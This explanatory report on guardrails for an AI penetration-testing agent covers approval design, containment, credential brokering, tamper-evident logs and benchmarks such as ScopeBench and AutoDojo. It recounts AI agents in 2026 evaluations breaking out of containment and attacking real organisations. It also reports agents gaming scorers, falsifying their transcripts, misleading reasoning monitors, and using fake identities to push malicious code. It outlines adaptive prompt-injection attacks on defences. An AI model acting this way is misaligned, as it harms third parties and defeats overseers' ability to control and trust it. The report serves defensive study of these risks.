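Asking a tired person to review a judge's rejections could cancel most of the judge's benefit. GLM-5.2 catches 87% of violations, but if the reviewer refused only 5% of those, the two together would stop about 4% of all violations. A reviewer who knows that a judge has already objected will surely be more careful than the testers were, but the shop would still be safer if rejections stood unless somebody had a good reason to overturn them.

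Other research supports asking for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited and argues that a system that escalates more actions can be less safe than one that escalates fewer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 105 of them, the user's review, or the lack of one, contributed to the damage. In 80 cases users had switched on automatic approval, some because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests in a session.

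*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, found that people may keep approving an agent's actions out of habit or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. A high approval rate is therefore a poor reason to give an agent more autonomy, and a team should look instead at how often people had to reverse the agent's actions.

Attackers may exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them harmless-looking summaries. At the shop, an intruder could set off dozens of false alerts about administrators before attacking a real administrator's account. A sudden rise in approval requests should itself trigger an alert.

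Letting users write their own rules doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that, among its first 94 participants, users' own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than asking users about individual actions, and 19 points less than automatic review. Only 16 participants wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The shop has an advantage over these participants because it can base its rules on a signed scope, but a second person should still check the rules before the run.

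### What to show the person who approves

An approval request that shows only a command is often useless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a short command that looks routine but runs a script that could do anything. The shop's remaining requests should instead describe the effect, such as "Disable the account of the only administrator on duty", and explain how to undo it.

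*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the facts a person needs to judge an action may lie elsewhere in the run. Opening one more order page looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent has already opened four hundred. The harness should therefore show relevant counts and earlier steps, taken from its own log rather than the agent's description. Long explanations take longer to read, so the approval request should contain only the facts that could change the reviewer's decision.

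People may scrutinise plans more closely than single steps. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its permission requests. This suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't prove that they notice more dangers, since they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. The testing firm could ask the shop to approve each day's plan in the morning, with any risky tests listed separately, and interrupt the shop only for actions outside that plan.

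The approval must also apply to the action that runs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research showing that the approved action and the executed action can differ. A checksum of the arguments, like the one suggested for AgentCap's tokens, would tie each approval to one exact call.

### An order of decision

The rules should come first because they are fast and an attacker can't get around them with persuasive text. The judge model then reviews only the calls that the rules allow, and people make the few decisions that are too serious to leave to either.

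1. **Describe the action.** Software works out the target, account, kind of action and other details that the rules need. If it can't, it blocks the call.
2. **Apply the contract.** A denial is final during the run. Neither the judge nor the operator can override it, and only a newly signed scope can change the result.
3. **Pick out the serious actions.** If the action is on the list that requires approval, the harness asks the responsible person, whatever the judge might think of it.
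4. **Let safe actions run.** Log searches and similar actions that change nothing go ahead without further checks.
5. **Ask the judge about the rest.** It sees the signed scope, the user's request and the earlier calls, but nothing that the target returned. If it approves, the call runs.
6. **Return rejections to the agent.** The agent receives the reason and can try something else. If it repeatedly attempts the same forbidden thing, the harness pauses the run and calls a person.

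The sixth step matters because placing the rules first makes the judge less precise. Once the rules have removed the obvious violations, most of the calls the judge rejects will be legitimate. If these calls are returned to the agent, it has to try again, but sending each one to a person would use up the attention needed for the third step.

When limiting repeated rejections, the shop should count repeated attempts at the same target or action, not simply add up all rejections, because false alarms accumulate. Anthropic stops Claude Code and calls the user after three rejections in a row or twenty in a session. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would reach twenty by mistake after about 5,000 legitimate calls, which is the testing agent's whole engagement. With GLM-5.2's rate of 7.2%, it would reach twenty after fewer than 280 calls, or more than three times a day.

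After a call is rejected, an agent may also try to reach the same result another way. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. The reason the harness returns should therefore name the forbidden result as well as the rejected call. For example, "do not change who owns an order" rules out more than "do not open this page".

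The following cases show where each decision falls:

| Proposed action | Rules | Judge | Person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the checkout's redirect to the payment provider | Deny | Not asked | Not asked | Blocked |
| Open account A's test order from account B | Allow | Allows | Not asked | Runs |
| Open a page that would transfer an order to another customer | Allow, since nobody knew of the page | Rejects | Called if the agent persists | Blocked; the agent reports the page |
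| Scan stage.example.com at an address outside the sixteen | Deny | Not asked | The shop may sign a wider scope | Blocked until it does |
| Search the login records of one account | Allow | Not asked | Not asked | Runs |
| Isolate a clerk's laptop, the second that day | Allow | Allows | Reviews it afterwards | Runs |
| Disable an administrator's account | Require approval | Not asked | Decides | Waits, while the harness demands a new login |

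The third case is the least secure because it depends entirely on a judge that misses 6% to 13% of violations even when nobody is trying to deceive it. After the first such discovery, the testing firm should add the page to the rules so that the next attempt doesn't depend on the judge.

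## Containing the execution environment

All the guardrails described so far can fail on the same call. Containment limits the damage when that happens. It applies to the execution environment, the machine that runs the agent's commands. A designer should assume that the agent may gain full control of that machine, so the controls have to be outside it.

The testing agent needs six containment controls: an isolated machine, a list of permitted network destinations, credentials it can use but not read, limits on speed and spending, logs it can't alter, and a way to stop it that works without its cooperation. In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed cases in which some of these controls were missing. Most of the cases come from tests of hacking ability in which the testers had deliberately turned off the usual safeguards, so containment was almost the only protection left.

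### A shared service that led to the internet

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents ran in isolated environments with no direct internet access, but they could install software from a package service inside OpenAI's network. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that agents exploited unknown vulnerabilities in this service and reached the internet through it from 8 July. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data sets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production workers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also took over parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

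The package service also let the agents cooperate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the automatic scorer. The three researchers, from the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had to leave much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Some details may therefore be wrong.

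OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the package service, and an internal team noticed some disallowed access around that time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The company took that installation offline, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed its tests on 7 July. The next day, agents got out through a different weakness in the same kind of service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

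Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible only on 20 July, after an alert about unusual activity in its systems. It has since removed the package service from this environment, required high-risk code to run in virtual machines, and put two independent layers of network controls around those machines. It has also barred high-risk workloads from reaching the internet indirectly through other services.

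### Connections left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environments, had left the connection open.

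Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to get further into one security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real.

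Nobody noticed the three incidents while they were happening. The earliest dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact in July had not detected the activity either. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first review had missed.

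Anthropic initially considered these cases closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It now says that Mythos 5 ignored strong evidence that it was on the real internet, and that when researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer evidence, the model kept taking harmful actions until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Better training seems to help, but 30% is still high for an agent with an open internet connection.

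In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to block internet access by default and to check the configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to state the scope in the prompt and to use a live monitor that can end the run.

According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that internet access was unintentionally available in a few cases. A testing firm that rents its environment should therefore do its own check of the network, since one supplier's mistake can affect all its customers.

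### Internet access granted on purpose

The UK's AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a security challenge. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's limits. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

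AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitor for the evaluation itself, and it had not told the agents not to use the internet in this way. It is now adding finer network controls and live monitoring, and its staff will have to justify each decision to grant internet access.

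No agent escaped its sandbox (its isolated environment) in these runs. EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* (2026) treats what happened as an authorisation failure, which needs a different remedy from a sandbox escape. A stronger virtual machine would not have helped AISI, because the agents used a permitted connection.

### The missing guardrail in each case

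| Case | Route to outside systems | Missing or ineffective guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | A shared package service | Isolation of the service and of the agents from one another; a stop after the first alerts |
| Anthropic's models at Irregular | A connection left open by mistake | A network check before the run; a written scope; live monitoring |
| Meta's models at Irregular | A connection left open by mistake | A network check before the run |
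| AISI's 122 runs | Internet access granted on purpose | A list of permitted destinations; live monitoring; a rule against acting on outsiders |

The evidence is strongest for restricting network access. In every case, the agents could reach systems unrelated to their task, and blocking that access would probably have prevented the harm regardless of the models' reasoning. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments. The evidence for live monitoring is nearly as strong, because it took from three days at AISI to about seven months for Anthropic's January incident before anyone noticed.

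In all these cases, the agents overreached. No outsider had hijacked them, and no operator had asked them to attack these organisations. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how well containment would work against a skilled attacker who steers the agent towards a particular gap in it.

They also can't provide a failure rate. Dividing Anthropic's six runs by 141,006 would give a very small number, but the review missed at least one incident, and most of the runs may never have given the model a chance to do harm. AISI's runs were not independent, because some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. Other organisations may have had incidents that they never noticed or disclosed.

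Still, the shop's testing agent closely resembles the agents in these tests. Its job is to break into systems, it may run for days, and a firm with access to a less restricted model will see fewer refusals. The main difference is that its target is on a live network, so the testing firm can't simply disconnect the agent.

### A separate machine for each engagement

The agent's commands should run in a virtual machine, which has its own operating system, rather than in an ordinary container, which shares its host's. The testing firm can create a new machine for the shop's engagement and delete it after five days. The machine should hold no other client's data and no passwords for the firm's own systems.

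A virtual machine can also fail. In OpenAI's incident, agents gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox on 9 July. When one of them then tried to connect to the internet, separate network controls blocked it. It got out only through the package service, which was allowed to bypass those controls.

The shop's testing agent should therefore have no package service. The firm can install the scanners and programming libraries before the run and make that part of the disk read-only. If the agent needs another tool during the test, a person can check and add it. This will cause some delays, but a five-day test of one web shop shouldn't need many new tools. The policy engine, the request tool and the logs run on other machines, so an agent that takes over its own machine doesn't also control its guardrails.

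### Network destinations and name lookups

The network should block every connection that isn't on a list of approved ones. The list has to cover name lookups too, in which a computer asks for the address behind a name such as shop.example.com. A lookup for an unfamiliar name normally reaches a server run by the name's owner, so it can carry data out even when the firewall blocks all other traffic.

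For the shop, the list is short:

| Part of the system | Connections it may make | Names it may look up |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine with the shell | The request tool only | None |
| Request tool | 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.15 | Names ending in example.com |
| Harness | The model's provider, the log store and the shop's approval service | Those three |

The request tool can send its lookups straight to the shop's own name server, which the firm adds to the list for that purpose only. The agent can still discover a new subdomain such as stage.example.com, but can't connect to it if its address is outside the sixteen. The rules should also cover IPv6, the newer address system, because a firewall that filters only the older kind may let IPv6 traffic through.

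Two firewalls should enforce the list, one on the host of the virtual machine and one at the edge of the firm's network, with different administrator credentials. Before each run, a script inside the virtual machine should try to contact a server the firm owns but has left off the list, and to look up a name that is also off the list. If either attempt succeeds, the run doesn't start. This check would probably have exposed the open connections at Irregular. The firm should repeat it during the run, since somebody may change the network after the run starts.

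Some providers of hosted models offer a web search that runs on the provider's own computers, so its requests never pass through the testing firm's firewall. The firm should turn the search off for this engagement.

The shop itself is the route that the firm can't close. Some weaknesses let a visitor make a website's server send requests to other machines, and the agent's job includes looking for them. If the agent finds one, the shop could become a way out, as the package service did at OpenAI. During the test, the shop can limit its server's outgoing connections to the few it needs. One of these is to the payment provider, which the shop contacts for every order, so the shop should use the provider's test mode or leave out the final payment step.

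### Credentials the agent can use but not read

In credential brokering, a separate program, the broker, holds the passwords and adds them to the agent's requests. For example, the model might request a page "as account B". If the policy engine allows the request, the broker inserts the login and sends the request. The broker also removes any login tokens from the reply, since a token can work as well as a password until it expires. Anthropic similarly requires external testers to keep the keys for its models outside the test environment.

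OpenAI's incident shows why each agent also needs its own credentials. Many workloads shared one credential for the package service, and agents used it to leave messages for one another without having to break anything. After discovering that agents had taken over the service, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads. The shop's broker can give each sub-agent separate access that ends with its task, which also makes each request in the logs traceable to the sub-agent that made it.

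The agent may also find passwords on its own. On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public data set and shared them with the other agents. If the testing agent finds an employee's password in a file on the shop's site, it should report the password as a serious finding but not use it to log in. The request tool should reject any login that doesn't come from the broker. The shop can then check whether the password works.

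Brokering prevents a hijacked agent from passing account B's password to an outsider or using it after the engagement, but the agent can still misuse the account while it has access.

### Limits on speed, quantity and spending

A speed limit protects the shop from overload, but it does little to limit the total damage. At five requests a second, the agent could send 2.16 million requests in five days. In half an hour, it could contact 9,000 targets, the same number that Anthropic's research model scanned. The shop should therefore also cap total requests, for example at 100,000, and ask the testing firm to explain why it needs more if the agent reaches the cap.

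The runs in Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A testing agent could have a shorter limit, such as four hours per test, after which the harness ends the session and a person reviews the results before starting another. This would interrupt some legitimate work, and the agent could lose track of a promising lead, but it would give someone a regular chance to notice problems.

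The firm can set the spending limit in its account with the model's provider. Some configurations of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, so five days of continuous work would cost $2,160, and a cap of $3,000 would leave some room. The agent should have no way to pay for anything else. Mythos 5 tried to find money for a phone number during its incident, and an agent with a company card might have succeeded.

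### Logs the agent cannot alter

Investigators can only reconstruct an incident if the agent hasn't changed the evidence. Agents in the OpenAI incident researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts because they thought the scorer would read them. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent successfully falsified the record by running a different command from the one it appeared to run. All the cases they saw were small, but investigators need more than a command log produced by the agent's own machine.

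The firewall, the broker and the request tool should each keep their own record and send it to a store that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit or delete old ones. Software can then compare the records. If the request tool recorded 405 requests and the firewall recorded 412, something on the network has bypassed the tool.

A chain of checksums makes later changes visible. If *e*ₙ is the *n*th log entry and *H* is a function that calculates a checksum, the store saves

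*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

with each entry. Changing one old entry changes its checksum and every later one. Somebody who controls the whole store could still recalculate the chain, so the testing firm should send the latest checksum to the shop every hour. The shop can then detect a change even if an employee of the testing firm made it. The chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, which is why the separate records are also necessary.

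The live monitor should rely mainly on these records, not on the agent's explanations. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. OpenAI says that its current monitor, which also reads reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Both findings come from applying new monitors to known incidents. Reading the reasoning may well help, but a convincing wrong explanation can mislead a monitor that depends on that reasoning.

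### Stopping the agent

The model may ignore an instruction to stop, so a reliable stop uses controls that don't depend on the agent's machine. First, the network firewall closes all of the agent's connections. The broker then cancels the agent's credentials, and the host freezes the virtual machine with its memory intact so that investigators can examine it. The shop should also be able to block the testing firm's addresses at its own firewall without contacting the firm.

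The firm has to decide in advance what triggers the stop. A connection blocked at the firewall should stop the run automatically. The request tool should already have rejected any address outside the list, so a block there means an earlier guardrail has failed. A denial by the policy engine is a poor trigger, since the checkout's ordinary redirects cause denials too.

For less certain alarms, OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule might have changed the decision on 27 June, when staff knew that agents were scanning the network but let the evaluation continue. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends a run when nobody responds. The shop's test could work the same way, with network access that expires every ten minutes unless the harness and the monitor both renew it, so a crash in either one would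 close the connection.

The agent also needs a way to give up. In Anthropic's January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task. Impossible or broken tasks also contributed to the OpenAI and AISI incidents. A commercial test can become impossible if, for example, the shop's site goes down overnight. The harness should pause the run when the target stops responding and accept "I can't complete this test" as a valid result.

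Stopping an agent may not remove the access it gained. On 19 July, another group of OpenAI's agents regained administrator access to the package service using material earlier agents had left there. OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all workloads of the model family involved. On 29 July, it found one more version still running. After stopping the testing agent, the firm should change the passwords of both test accounts, delete any accounts or files the agent created at the shop, and check that no sub-agent is still running.

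## Testing whether the guardrails work

Any of these guardrails can fail because of a mistake in its design, its configuration or the way it fits with the others. A test plan can look for the cheapest failures first:

1. State the claim that the tests should support.
2. Check that no path to a tool avoids the guardrail.
3. Replay known good and bad runs.
4. Test the whole agent, both on tasks that tempt it out of scope and against attackers who adapt.
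5. Switch guardrails off one at a time.
6. Repeat the tests whenever the model or the harness changes.

The testing firm should do all of this on an isolated copy of the shop, with a stand-in for the payment provider. Most of the incidents of summer 2026 began as tests with the usual safeguards off, so the network around the copy has to stay closed, even in step five.

### A claim that a test can contradict

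A testable claim needs to include the exact version of the agent, the kind of harm, the unit to count and the highest acceptable rate. "The agent stays in scope" is too vague. For the shop, the claim could be that at most 1% of the agent's four-hour sessions send a request to an unauthorised address, while the agent still completes at least 75% of a set of legitimate tests.

A failure rate should specify whether it is per call or per session, because the rate per call looks much smaller. If each session has 200 calls and one session in 25 contains a single forbidden call, the failure rate is 4% of sessions but only 0.02% of calls. A claim about hijacking should also specify how many attempts the attacker gets and what the attacker can see.

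The test for operator misuse is simpler. A colleague tries to start a run with an altered scope file, then tries to start one from the account of someone who has left the firm. Both attempts should fail every time.

### Every path to a tool

Surapani and colleagues define a tool invocation as any request by the model that causes an outside system to read, write, compute or transmit something. This broad definition is useful for an inventory, because listing only the obviously dangerous tools will miss some paths. The shop's testing agent can reach the outside through its request tool, redirects, the shell, programs it writes, sub-agents and possibly the model provider's own web search.

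For each path, the firm can repeat the pre-run network check, which tries to reach a server left off the list, and also look for a denial in the policy engine's log:

| Did the request fail? | Did the policy engine record a denial? | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The policy engine covers this path |
| Yes | No | Something else stopped the request, and the path bypasses the policy engine |
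| No | Yes | The policy engine decides, but nothing enforces its decision |
| No | No | The path is open |

The second result is acceptable for the shell, which has no network route and therefore relies on the firewall. For any other path, it means one layer is missing. Proofs about a policy engine don't replace this check, because they hold only if every call reaches the engine.

### Replaying known runs

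In a replay test, the firm feeds recorded tool calls to a guardrail without executing them. This requires few resources and lets the firm test a policy engine on exactly the same cases after every change. In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) require anyone who contributes a test task to supply one run that breaks the scope and one that stays within it, and they replay both to check the scoring. The shop could replay a similar pair of runs for each of its nine rules. Judge models can be tested on the 100 expert-labelled runs that Caldwell and colleagues released with ScopeJudge.

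The good runs are as important as the bad ones. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceSafe*, took successful runs by ordinary agents and edited single steps to introduce one of twelve problems, such as a planted instruction, a leaked key or an invented argument. They then asked 20 guard models to classify more than 1,000 runs. The table shows four of those guards when they had only to say whether a run was safe:

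| Guard | Problems caught, worst and best category | Harmless runs cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, a general model | 97% to 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, a general model | 39% to 100% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-120b, a general model | 17% to 99% | 65% |
| Llama3-8B, a specialised guard | 0% to 100% | 98% |

Qwen3-1.7B would look excellent in a report that counted only the problems caught, but it rejected every harmless run. Llama3-8B cleared nearly every harmless run but caught fewer than 7% of the problems in ten of the twelve categories.

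The wording of the question also had a large effect. Qwen3-14B cleared 14% of the harmless runs when asked for a yes or no, and 84% when it had to choose from a list of broad risk categories. But with the list, it did worse on some kinds of problem. A firm should therefore replay runs with the exact prompt its judge will use.

Chen and colleagues also found that a guard's performance correlated (0.79) with its ability to read structured data, the format of tool calls, but had almost no relation to its resistance to jailbreaks. A model's good safety score as a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that it will check an agent well.

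Scores also vary between test sets. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 classified 65.9% of runs correctly on one set and 91.8% on another. In *ToolSafe* (2026), which tests guards on single steps, GPT-4o caught 44% of the unsafe steps in one set and 99% in another. Benchmarks that supply a different policy with each case, such as DynaBench, which *UniGuard* (2026) describes, may be the closest match to a penetration test, but the shop would learn more from recorded runs against its own site.

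Replay can't show what an agent does after a denial. *ATBench* (2026) is a set of completed runs, so it measures how well guards judge those runs, not how often deployed agents misbehave. To learn either, the firm has to run the agent.

### Tasks that an agent can solve only by leaving scope

ScopeBench tests the whole agent for overreach. It has 30 web security tasks, each in its own isolated environment. In each task, the agent has to find a secret code called a flag, which it can reach only by doing something the scope forbids.

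One of these tasks is the helpdesk case, in which the client forbade changing ticket ownership. The flag is a code in the hidden ticket. The agent may try to open the ticket, but the helpdesk denies it access. An agent that respects the scope then reports that it could not get the code.

Each model attempted every task three times under each of three sets of instructions: one with no restrictions, one with an informal scope and one with a formal scope. With eight models and 30 tasks, this gave 2,160 runs, of which 1,440 had a scope. The unrestricted runs show whether the model can solve the task at all.

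Caldwell and colleagues looked for violations in two ways, the first of which was mechanical. Software generates a new flag for each run, so an agent that submits the right flag under a scope must have broken that scope. They proved 227 violations this way.

The mechanical check can't prove that the other agents stayed in scope, so a judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, read the 1,213 scoped runs that had not produced a correct flag. It was not told which model had produced each run. It had a list of the forbidden actions and had to cite the call that broke the scope. It found 331 more runs with violations. In 46 of them, the flag appeared in a tool's output but the agent never submitted it. In the other 285, the agent crossed the boundary without finding the flag.

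| Model | Tasks solved without restrictions | Violations proved | Flagged among the rest | Adherence | Adherence, corrected for judge errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 9.4% | 22.7% | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 32.2% | 49.2% | 34.4% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 67.8% | 23.3% | 44.2% | 42.8% | 47.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 18.9% | 32.2% | 55.0% | 60.8% |
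| GLM-5.2 | 54.4% | 13.3% | 25.0% | 65.0% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4% | 20.0% | 24.3% | 60.6% | 66.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12.2% | 4.4% | 20.9% | 75.6% | 83.5% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 4.4% | 9.3% | 86.7% | 95.6% |

Adherence, the share of scoped runs without a violation, ranged from 34.4% to 86.7%. Trinity scored highest, but it solved only 12.2% of the tasks even without restrictions, so it may often have failed to reach the scope boundary at all. The comparison between the two strongest models is more informative because Opus 4.8 solved more tasks than Sonnet 4.6 and still stayed in scope about twice as often.

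Formal wording had no consistent effect. Across all eight models, the violation rate was 0.4 percentage points lower with the informal message than with a formal brief that listed the rules of engagement, with an uncertainty of about five points either way. Individual models differed more, with Opus breaking the informal scope 11.1 points more often than the formal one and Qwen 7.8 points less often, but 30 tasks are too few to establish such differences. These findings are compatible with the AISI result, in which one added sentence greatly reduced Astra's attacks, because that sentence added a rule, while ScopeBench's two versions had much the same rules in different styles.

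These rates should not serve as forecasts for the shop. Every task forced the agent to either fail or go outside the scope, whereas a real engagement usually offers legitimate work. Hunting for a flag also resembles a hacking competition, which might have made the models more cautious or more reckless.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The judge flagged some runs that contained no violation, so the uncorrected figures overstate how often the models committed violations. To measure this error, a security expert reviewed 50 runs that the judge had flagged and 50 that it had cleared, without seeing its verdicts. The expert agreed with 36 of the 50 flags and found no violations in the cleared runs.

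The judge's sensitivity, the share of real violations that it flags, was 100% in this sample. Its specificity is the share of clean runs that it does not flag. The judge flagged 27.3% of the 1,213 runs, and 14 of every 50 flags were wrong, so false flags made up about 7.6% of the runs. The 72.7% that it did not flag were all clean, which gives a specificity of 72.7 / (72.7 + 7.6), or 90.5%.

Let *v* be the true violation rate among runs without a correct flag, and *q* the share of them that the judge flags. The flags consist of the real violations it catches and the clean runs it gets wrong:

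*q* = *Se* × *v* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *v*)

*Se* is the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. Solving for *v* gives

*v* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

For Opus 4.8, the mechanical check proved violations in 9.4% of the scoped runs, and the judge flagged 22.7% of the rest.

1. Without a correction, the violation rate is 0.094 + 0.906 × 0.227 = 0.300, so adherence is 70.0%.
2. With the correction, *v* = (0.227 + 0.905 − 1) / (1 + 0.905 − 1) = 0.132 / 0.905 = 0.146.
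3. The total violation rate becomes 0.094 + 0.906 × 0.146 = 0.226, so adherence is 77.4%.

In other words, the judge flagged 37 of Opus's runs, and about 24 of those flags were probably right.

The corrected figure depends on a small sample. An expert who finds nothing wrong in 50 cleared runs can't rule out that about 6% of all cleared runs contain a violation. If 6% did, the judge's sensitivity would be about 82%, and Opus's adherence would be about 75%. The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes equally often with every model. Caldwell and colleagues give a range of 63.2% to 90.8% for the corrected figure, which accounts for uncertainty from the audit and the choice of tasks.

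### Using the same design to compare guardrails

ScopeBench ran every model in the same harness, so its results compare models, not guardrails. Caldwell and colleagues suggest also using it to compare guardrails, by keeping the model, tasks and instructions the same and changing only the controls in the harness. For the shop, the firm could run one model with no guardrails, then with the address rule, then with both the rule and the judge.

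An agent can't get the flag in these tasks without going out of scope, so each correct flag shows that the guardrails let at least one forbidden action through. If the firm runs each version of the harness on the same tasks and compares the results task by task, differences in task difficulty largely cancel out.

ScopeBench counts a forbidden request as a violation even if the target rejects it. That is sensible for judging a model, but a guardrail test must also measure whether the guardrail stops such requests. The firm should change the scoring to record separately how often the agent proposed a forbidden action and how often the action ran. If the agent proposes many forbidden actions and the guardrail stops them all, the guardrail works but the model is a poor choice.

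These tasks can't measure how much a guardrail hinders legitimate work, because none of them has a permitted solution. A harness that blocked every call would get a perfect score. The firm also needs tasks that the agent can finish within the scope, so that it can count how many the agent completes and how many legitimate calls the guardrails deny. Caldwell and colleagues plan to add tasks with both a permitted and a forbidden route.

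### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates protection

ScopeBench has no attacker, so hijacking needs a separate test. The standard benchmark for several years was *AgentDojo* (2024), which has 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. Each case combines a user's task with an attacker's goal and plants an instruction in something the agent reads. Software then checks whether the agent completed the task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. There are published *AgentDojo* results for many of the defences tested against planted instructions, including CaMeL and AgentCap.

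Its weakness as a security test is that the attack text is the same every time. A filter can score well by recognising only the usual phrases, but a real attacker whose text fails will try different wording.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, measured the difference. They tested ten defences with AgentDojo's fixed attack and then with an attacking model that revised the planted text over six rounds. The attacking model didn't know which defence it faced and learned only how often each version succeeded. These are the results for four defences around GPT-4o-mini:

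| Defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Adapting attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, a filter | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter, a filter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI, a filter | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT, a filter with checks on tool calls | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let through more than a quarter of the adapted ones. PIGuard and ProtectAI also removed harmless text that the agent needed, and each reduced the number of ordinary tasks it completed by a quarter to a half. DRIFT lowered task completion by 18 percentage points with this model and by about 25 with Claude Haiku 4.5.

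Defences that restrict actions resisted attack better. With GPT-4o-mini, the adapting attack succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, which lowered task completion by at most 7 points. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but with four of the five models it also reduced completion of ordinary tasks the most. Progent looks much better here than it did against false statements, where it barely helped. The attacks differed, so neither figure is a general measure of Progent's protection.

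The adaptive attack sometimes succeeded less often than the fixed one, mainly against weak defences, because Ma and colleagues required its text to differ from the existing attacks it started from. A tester should therefore run both and report the higher success rate.

The attack also succeeded more often when the user's request was more open-ended. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adapting attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user had specified the action and all its details, and in 54.2% when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document asked. The shop's testing agent is closer to the second case, since it decides most of its next steps from the site's replies. Tests with fully specified tasks would therefore overstate how well its guardrails work.

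### Stronger attackers and a wider range of attacks

Six rounds is not many, and attackers with more knowledge and resources do better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and planted instructions. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but most of the defences let through over 90% of attacks once the attackers adapted. Some attackers had full knowledge of the defence, and people helped to write many of the attacks. Few intruders at a small web shop would have such resources, so the result is closer to a worst case than to what the shop should expect.

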